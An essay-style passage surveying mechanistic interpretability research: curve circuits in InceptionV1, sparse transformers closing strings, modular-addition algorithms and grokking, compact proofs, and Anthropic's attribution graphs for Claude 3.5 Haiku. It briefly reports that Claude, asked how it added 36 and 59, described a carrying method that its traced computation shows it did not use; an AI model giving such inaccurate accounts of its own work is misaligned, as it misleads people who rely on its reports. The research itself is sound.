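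The handmade network's success is strong evidence that the explanation doesn't assume what it should explain. Someone who writes weights by hand has to turn every part of the explanation into numbers, which they can do with "put positive weights along an arc" but not with "this neuron detects curves." If the explanation had left some clever part unexplained, the builders would not have known which weights to write for it, and the network would not have worked.

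The size of the program matters too. Copying all the learned weights into a new network would reproduce the curve detectors perfectly but teach the person copying them nothing. Olah put the size of the curve circuit at about 50,000 parameters. A short program that generates most of the same behaviour must contain general rules about how curves arise from lines, and those rules are what a reader wants from the explanation.

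But a successful rebuild proves only that the written algorithm can detect curves. The case that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm also depends on the learned weights, from which the researchers took it. A stricter test than a match on drawn curves would be to replace InceptionV1's learned neurons with the handmade ones and measure how many photographs it still classifies correctly, since the small, unexplained weights might matter there. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah said that researchers could splice handwritten parts into a network in this way, and called it a very high standard of understanding. Olah's talk does report an effect on the classifier for a different circuit, where removing a detector for heads and necks facing right made InceptionV1 misclassify animals that face right.

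### What the curve work left open

Curve detectors are unusually easy to study because they are close to the pixels and researchers can draw as many test curves as they like. Higher up, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can no longer read the algorithm from the weights. Olah and colleagues found that the network sometimes forms a clean feature and then mixes it with others. In one layer it has a car detector, built from windows above and wheels below, and in the next layer it spreads the car information over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suspected that it saves neurons.

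Even in the early layers, neurons were not always the right units. The curve neurons in the fifth layer left gaps in the orientations they covered. *Curve Detectors* attributed these gaps partly to other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers, found more curve features that fill gaps, and split some of the mixed neurons into more specific features. The original chain was sound for the curve features it covered, but it omitted others.

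The explanation of curve detectors also covered only a small part of the network. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Understanding a neuron here often meant knowing what it responds to. Only a few circuits had been explained as thoroughly as the one for curves, which took months instead of the planned week.

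The chain to pixels also doesn't explain why training produces curve detectors. Training rewarded InceptionV1 only for naming the right category. Olah and colleagues saw similar neurons in several other vision models, including some trained on photographs of places, which suggests that curves are useful for many visual tasks. That is a plausible partial explanation, but it doesn't explain why curve detectors also respond to short lines that stick out from the curve at right angles. This response might help with wheel spokes or fur, or it might be a side effect of an easy way to build the circuit. *Curve Detectors* doesn't favour any one explanation. The handmade network can't show why training produces curve detectors, because its builders chose to include them.

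### A language model with few connections

Superposition is a serious obstacle in language models too. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to deal with it after training, by looking for cleaner features in the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent it during training instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

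One of their tasks was to close a string, which in Python is text enclosed in matching single or double quotation marks. After `print("hello`, the model should continue with a double quotation mark, so it must carry information forward from the opening mark. Language models do this with attention heads. Each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current position.

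The circuit that Gao and colleagues found has four main parts:

1. A neuron in the first layer is positive on an opening quotation mark of either type. This is the quote detector.
2. A second neuron in that layer is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so its sign gives the type.
3. A head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head picks out the position of the opening mark.
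4. The same head uses the type neuron as its value. It copies a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one, and this number tips the prediction towards the matching mark.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Most of the other nodes are points where these parts take in or pass on numbers. None of the steps relies on a prior ability to close strings. The two neurons get their input directly from the numbers that represent each token, so the chain ends at a grounded component after two steps.

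To find such circuits, the researchers removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss on a task at 0.15, roughly an 86% probability of the right answer. They removed nodes by freezing them at their average activation over the training data rather than setting them to zero. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, but did much worse when they froze only the circuit. These tests show that the circuit matters and is nearly enough by itself, while the explanation of how it works comes from the nine connections.

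The four parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but closing a string uses only nine. Some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others did not. "Quote detector" is therefore a reliable description for this task but may be incomplete elsewhere.

The researchers could also predict a mistake from a second circuit, which determines whether the model writes one closing bracket, for a flat list, or two, for a list nested inside another. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, and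 the circuit should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does fail on long lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability, which no one would have expected from a label such as "nesting detector".

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with equal loss on the training text. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They described sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. The evidence is also limited to 20 simple tasks. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each.

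Most people want explanations of models that already exist. For these, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, and reported preliminary results. This adds a step that the explanation of the curve circuit doesn't need, because a complete account of the sparse model explains the ordinary one only to the extent that both compute things in the same way. To encourage this, the researchers switched between the models partway through a forward pass during training and penalised any change in the output, but two models can produce the same output through different computations.

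Work in 2026 has examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and the small ordinary model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for circuits by decomposing weights into sparse parts. Olah's point about circles still applies to explanations of single weights, since they depend on knowing what the weight connects. Those connections are easy to check in the string circuit because the tokens are only two steps away.

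## Modular addition and the step first left unexplained

Arithmetic allows a stricter check than curves or quotation marks, because researchers know the right answer for every possible input and can test all of them. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add with a modulus of 113, and worked out its algorithm. Their account was unusually detailed, but it didn't explain how one layer performed its step of the algorithm. An explanation of that step in a closely related network followed almost two years later.

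### Addition as rotation

The network has an attention layer, then a middle layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and finally a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score is its prediction. Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as follows:

1. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. This puts the numbers on a circle, where adding 1 means rotating by the angle w.
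2. The attention and middle layers combine the two numbers in accordance with two identities from trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights apply a third identity:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results to get the score for c.

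The third step is easy for a network because each output has its own c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113. The network therefore needs no extra step to handle the wrapping around.

A modulus of 7 makes the numbers manageable. Let a = 3, b = 5 and w = 2π/7. The cosines of 3w and 5w are −0.901 and −0.223, and the sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The identities in step 2 then give

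cos(8w) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62
sin(8w) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78

For c = 0 the output weights are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.62. For c = 1 they are 0.62 and 0.78, so the score is 0.62² + 0.78² = 1. The right answer is 1, since 8 − 7 = 1. The table gives the scores for every candidate, with this frequency alone and with k = 1, 2 and 3 added together.

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
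|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but only narrowly. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer would trail by only about 0.0015, whichever frequency the network used. Extra frequencies widen the gap because their waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

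### How well the description fits

As evidence, Nanda and colleagues found that the weights representing the input numbers had sizeable components at only six frequencies, five of which later parts of the network used. The weights from the middle layer to the scores could be approximated using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55%. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the middle layer's activations. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the scores over all inputs and answers.

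They also replaced parts of the network with formulas, which comes close to the stricter test the curve researchers had not carried out. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Substituting the formulas for those neurons raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the middle layer's output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

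This is strong evidence that the scores come from cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). It also shows that the leftover parts mostly add noise.

### The layer that did the adding

The second step requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, but a ReLU neuron only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets negative results to zero. Attention can do some multiplication, and Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads produced products of sines and cosines. They did not explain how the middle layer turned its inputs into the outputs they had measured.

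At this point the explanation was transmissive. One could explain how the network adds by pointing out that its middle layer computes cos(w(a + b)), but a layer that computes this has already added a and b. That is a fair local explanation of why the score for 1 is highest for the single sum 3 + 5, but it doesn't explain how the network adds at all.

The account was still progress because it explained everything after the layer of ReLU neurons. It narrowed the question from how a network adds with a modulus of 113 to how that layer could produce a particular wave. The formulas for the 433 neurons couldn't answer the remaining question, because the researchers had fitted them to the neurons' outputs. Such a formula can predict a neuron's activation almost perfectly without explaining how the neuron computes it.

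Recording the layer's output for every pair of numbers wouldn't explain this step either, just as listing every multiplication in a large language model wouldn't explain how it recognises French.

### Adding up rectangles

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the layer in a slightly different network. It had a modulus of 59, and its attention always gave a and b the same weight, so the middle layer received the average of their representations. Each neuron reads this average with its own phase φ, an offset on the circle. Its input is proportional to

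½[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

Averaging already brings in a + b without multiplying a by b. But the resulting angle is half the one the output needs, so the layer has to double it.

ReLU makes the doubling possible. Cutting off the negative half of a wave leaves a row of humps, and a row of humps contains a weaker wave at twice the original frequency. The output weights pick out that weaker wave. The weight from a neuron with phase φ to the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with the phase doubled. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, adding up their contributions would amount to calculating an integral. Leaving aside the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which is the same for every neuron of that frequency, the result is

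∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score from the third identity, multiplied by ⅔. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral in the way students learn to approximate the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

Five neurons are enough to show this for 3 + 5 modulo 7. Here w(a + b)/2 is 4w, and the table omits the factor of 0.62 that all the neurons share.

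| Phase φ | cos(4w + φ) | After ReLU | Weight to c = 1 | Weight to c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.901 | 0 | 0.623 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.134 | 0.134 | −0.964 | −0.809 |
| 144° | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.309 |
| 216° | 0.474 | 0.474 | −0.551 | 0.309 |
| 288° | −0.691 | 0 | −0.045 | −0.809 |

Multiplying the third column by the fourth and adding the products gives a score of 0.531 for c = 1. Doing the same with the third and fifth columns gives 0.342 for c = 0. The second score is 0.64 times the first, and the exact formula gives a ratio of 0.62. None of the five neurons computes the modular sum, so this explanation is non-transmissive with respect to adding. It ends at grounded components: two input tokens, known weights and ReLU.

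The trained weights have this pattern. In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, a neuron's output phase was almost exactly double its input phase, and the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. Across all inputs, the neurons' sum differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They trained 150 more models from different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and most of those also had small errors, so the account describes most of these networks but not all.

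A result in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits this account well. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. When the phases are evenly spread, the contributions from x cancel, so only |x| should matter. The researchers trained a network with ReLU and a modulus of 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every sum right with |x| or x², but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing.

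Later mathematical work supports the idea that such a layer can add. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases and suitably matched output phases gives the correct sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Like the handmade curve detectors, this shows that the method works but not that trained networks use it.

### What an unexplained part costs

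Yip and colleagues also wanted a bound on the error that did not require running every input. The curve under the integral never has a slope steeper than 2, so a neuron's value differs from the curve's value at a nearby point by at most twice the distance between the two points. Adding up these limits, with an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled, gives a maximum error that holds for every a, b and c. This maximum is between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency.

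This bound is far above the actual error of 3% to 5%, but an error bound below 100% still gives some information about the layer. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of the integration. For instance, an excess in one region partly cancels a shortfall in the next, and they had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this way of judging an explanation. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that calculates a model's minimum accuracy from its weights, and proves that the program never overestimates. The researcher then scores the explanation separately on how few steps the program needs and how close the calculated minimum is to the true accuracy.

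Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do it by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The table compares three proofs, with results averaged over 151 models.

| Proof | Approximate steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
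| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Suppose a researcher labels one part of a model a "maximum finder" without explaining how it works. A proof can't use the label. It has to either run that part on every input, which makes the proof long, or assume that the part behaves as badly as possible, which weakens the guarantee. The effect of postponing an explanation can therefore be measured in the proof's length or the strength of its guarantee. For the addition network, running the middle layer on all 3,481 pairs takes hundreds of millions of steps. Yip and colleagues aimed for about as many steps as there are weights, in the tens of thousands.

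However, small errors can lower the score a lot. If ten parts of a network each shift an output by 0.1 in random directions, the total shift will typically be around 0.3. A proof that doesn't use the directions must allow for a shift of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately, the worst-case error grew to many times the actual error and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors partly cancel. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but leaves behind noise that nobody can bound with little computation.

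*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers found it. In practice, researchers have applied the method only to small models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle, and explores deriving proofs from crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers at once.

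### The Clock and the Pizza

Even a complete explanation of one network might not apply to another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and concluded in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the networks learned two different algorithms. One, which they called the Clock, is the method Nanda and colleagues had described. It combines the two inputs' points on a circle by multiplication, which keeps the result on the circle, at the angle w(a + b).

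The other method, the Pizza, averages the two points, which puts the result inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum land on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right slice. This is the method that Yip and colleagues later explained. Its scores carry an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is a weakness when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. With a modulus of 7, the factor is 0.62 for 3 + 5 but only 0.22 for 0 + 3. In the second sum, it reduces the right answer's lead over its neighbours from 0.38 to 0.08. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with one frequency alone and 91.4% accurate with three. Additional frequencies help because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

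Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by the scores. In a network whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance for a single frequency and the Clock formula explained 75%. When they gradually varied the attention from this fixed form to ordinary learned attention, networks changed abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Some networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and they left the others for later study.

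In 2025, McCracken and colleagues disputed that there are two algorithms. They argue that both are versions of one general method, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and together they leave only one. They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. This may well be true, but a claim this general doesn't settle whether the middle layers work the same way.

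In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at the layers directly, grouping neurons by frequency and examining each group's input. They did this in 703 trained models and in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement as the Pizza network, which is what averaging produces. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

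The difference in the scores still needs explaining, and Yip and colleagues had already found a likely reason for it. In their Pizza network, the Clock formula fitted the complete scores better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and this wave strengthens the right answer exactly where the Pizza's extra factor is small. A network can therefore average its inputs and still produce scores that look like a Clock's.

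If so, the formula that Nanda and colleagues gave for the scores still holds, but their network may not compute them through the multiplication that the identities suggest. Replacing neurons with fitted formulas couldn't have revealed this, because the outputs would be nearly the same either way. The integration account is then also more likely to apply to their network, although Yip and colleagues tested it only on networks with fixed attention.

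### Why training finds this method

None of this explains why a network learns to add with waves. That is a separate question, because the weights alone determine how the network adds. In 2023 the physicist Andrey Gromov wrote down suitable weights by hand for a network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLU. An explanation of how that network adds would be just as good, even though it was never trained. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a neuron that matches Gromov's formula almost perfectly in a model trained on a larger task that includes addition.

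Nanda and colleagues did study training as well. They gave their network 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. By measuring how much the network relied on its five final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could see that the change was less sudden than it looked:

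- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs.
- From then until about 9,400, the wave-based circuit formed, while the results on unseen pairs hardly changed.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded, and the results on unseen pairs improved abruptly.

The likely cause is weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training. The circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation to get the same answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

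He and colleagues explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. Its random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. These frequencies grow in parallel during training, and a frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and its output phase starts closer to double its input phase. Growth speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, so one soon dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery because the starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They proved this result for a simplified network early in training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a related network in which the inputs contain some frequencies more strongly than others, and predicts that the network learns the strongest first.

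This history still has gaps. McCracken and colleagues found that simple one-layer networks learn all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the input numbers, reduces this to a handful. They showed that a handful is enough but could not explain why training stops there. The same waves also appear in large language models that do arithmetic, although addition in a model such as Claude involves several pathways, and no one can check it by running every possible input.

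## Attribution graphs in Claude: arithmetic and line breaks

A language model adds numbers with the same layers it uses for everything else, so researchers can't study its addition as a separate small network. In 2025, Anthropic published a more general method and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, in which arrows run from the input tokens through active features to the model's next token. Following the arrows backwards from any feature shows which earlier features activated it.

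### A substitute for the neurons

A language model alternates between attention layers and layers of neurons, and only attention moves information between tokens. Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, which later layers read. Because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, using a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers of neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

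Swapping the transcoder in for the neurons gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. It only approximates the original, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt:

1. They measure how far the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons, at every layer and token, and add the difference back in. Each correction is an error node.
2. They record the original model's attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, and freeze them. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers.

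With these values fixed, the input to a feature t is a plain sum:

input to t = Σ (activation of s × weight from s to t)

Here s runs over the earlier features, the tokens and the error nodes, and each term is one arrow in the graph. A source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1, which a reader can compare with every other contribution.

A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing only 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph is still hard to read, so they manually group features with similar roles.

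### Two routes to 95

One of the prompts was "calc: 36+59=". Features for arithmetic are unusually easy to check, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature was active. The graph has two main paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Each number | one is near 36, the other near 60 | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
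| Both numbers | "near 36 plus near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Both routes lead to features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer "95". Neither route has to be fully precise, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit column explains each feature by simpler ones. Ending in 9 is a property of the token 59. A feature for adding something that ends in 9 mostly carries this information to the equals sign, so that step explains little. The next step explains more, because the feature for "6 plus 9" depends on both numbers, while each of its inputs concerns only one. The feature for sums ending in 5 is more general still, because it also gets input from other pairs, such as 7 and 8.

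Ameisen and colleagues show that the model could not have skipped the middle row. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions, say p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second, and the feature is active when the total is above a threshold, which we can set to zero. Suppose a feature detected sums equal to 5, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) are both positive. Adding them and regrouping gives

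[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

so at least one bracket is positive, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Neither equals 5. A general sum feature therefore can't get its input directly from features for single numbers. Something has to come in between, and in Claude it is a set of features that work like entries in an addition table.

This discharges much of the work of adding. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) points out that many people have also memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. That 6 and 9 lead to 5 is then a fact about the weights, and any further explanation has to come from training. The size route is less clear, because its features cover vague ranges and the researchers found it hard to distinguish features of different precision.

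Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by flipping groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Flipping "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, flipping "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which route would break, but not always the resulting number.

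Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. If the graph contains an arrow from A to B, suppressing A reduces B almost by construction, at least with attention frozen. The informative results are the effects further downstream, especially on the model's answer.

Labels were misleading even here. The researchers first took the "6 plus 9" feature for a feature of sums ending in 5, based on its activity in ordinary text. Under that label, the arrow to the real sum feature would have looked transmissive, with one "ends in 5" feature activating another. Plotting the feature over all 10,000 sums showed that the step did more than transmit. Presumably the opposite mistake can also happen, when two features with different labels respond to the same thing. For most subjects, nobody can make a complete plot to check.

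Asking Claude how it adds is no substitute for tracing the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph shows no such procedure. Claude learned to explain sums from explanations in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add.

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. In one example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The addition table is therefore a general part of the model. The graph explains how Claude adds better than why it does so here, since the researchers left open how the model recognises that a citation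 calls for addition.

### Seven Copenhagen features in a row

Some graphs contain chains that look like an explanatory regress. The correct completion of "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is Denmark. Ameisen and colleagues traced this prompt in a smaller research model with 18 layers, using transcoders trained separately for each layer. They found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each active because an earlier Copenhagen feature was.

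The path is harmless because it begins at the token "Copenhagen", and recognising that word needs little explanation. The repetition probably serves to amplify older information, which the running total would otherwise drown out as it tends to grow from layer to layer. But the middle of this path doesn't explain how the model gets from a city to a country.

The cross-layer transcoder collapses all seven into features in the first layer. For the same prompt, it reduced the average path length from 3.7 steps to 2.3. This makes the graph easier to follow but may make it less accurate. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits it.

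### Paths that begin at an error node

An error node has arrows going out and none coming in, so it ends a chain. It isn't a grounded component, though, because nobody knows what it represents. If a feature gets most of its input from error nodes, the graph leaves most of that input unexplained.

Error nodes also ensure that the adjusted replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that the explanation is right. A better test is to run the replacement model without error nodes. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report that the best version then chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, which made the test harder than one on ordinary text. The average error in reconstructing the neurons' outputs was about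 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Two further scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the tokens to the output. In one example from the 18-layer model, a sentence about patent examiners, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes.

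The two scores differ because the losses from error nodes compound along a path. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input to every node, a path with two steps keeps 64% of its influence traceable to tokens, and a path with five keeps only 33%. This loss should be greatest in long chains of reasoning, which most need explaining.

Some attribution graphs are missing almost all of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and Claude refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could trace the refusal back to features for refusing but couldn't trace why those features had become active.

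Features may also reproduce the right activations through a different mechanism from the original model's. To check this, the researchers disturbed the original model and the adjusted replacement in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of change had a similarity of roughly 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

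Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stressed that the number is hard to pin down, that their published examples are the successes, and that even those capture a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is an impression, and the team chose its own prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would work on a random one. It is still a useful reminder, when looking at a tidy diagram, that most attempts failed.

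### Why the model looked at that token

Freezing attention causes a different kind of gap. Consider this text, which Claude completes with "Sally":

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

The original graph has arrows from the first "Sally" straight to the prediction "Sally". This chain reaches the tokens in very few steps and passes through no error node, but it explains almost nothing. The model used attention to pick "Sally" from all the earlier words, and because the graph takes the attention pattern as given, it doesn't explain that choice.

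The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question. Claude is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers B. The graph traces this answer to the "B" beside 1945. It doesn't show why the model attended to that option, which is the hard part of the question. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that in many such cases their graphs were essentially useless.

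Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap four months later. If the activations at the current token are a sum of features aᵢuᵢ, and those at an earlier token are a sum bⱼvⱼ, then an attention head's score for the match between query and key is

score = Σ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

where a and b are the strengths of the features, u and v are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key weights. (There are also terms for constants and reconstruction errors.) Each term belongs to a pair of features, so a researcher can list the pairs that drew the head's attention to a token.

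For "Aunt Sally", the list gives a two-stage explanation. At the first "Sally", some heads look for a title in front of a first name and find "Aunt", which activates a feature for names of aunts and uncles. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally". When the researchers removed that feature from what these heads could match, Claude guessed generic aunt names instead of "Sally". The explanation now ends at the words "Aunt" and "Sally" and includes the choice between them, although the researchers had not yet studied how word order affects it.

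The multiple-choice case improved less. The attention heads that select B respond to "correct answer" features on the text of that option. Suppressing these features on B and adding them to another option can switch Claude's answer to that option. But this doesn't explain how the model worked out which answer was correct. In the graph, the feature appears to combine "1945, in the context of the end of the war" with features from the question, but the earlier steps are hidden in error nodes, which stand for computation the graph doesn't explain. Most of the explanation is therefore still postponed, although we can now describe the missing part more precisely.

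Kamath and colleagues got further with a simpler case, in which Claude answers "yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "no" when asked if it is red. They found one set of heads whose attention increases when the two words fit together and another whose attention increases when they clash. Yellow and banana raise the attention score in the first set and lower it in the second, while red and banana do the reverse. They had expected Claude to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that Claude first computes the sum. Here the "correct answer" feature gets its input from comparisons that don't themselves involve a notion of correctness, though this doesn't explain why the weights match yellow with bananas.

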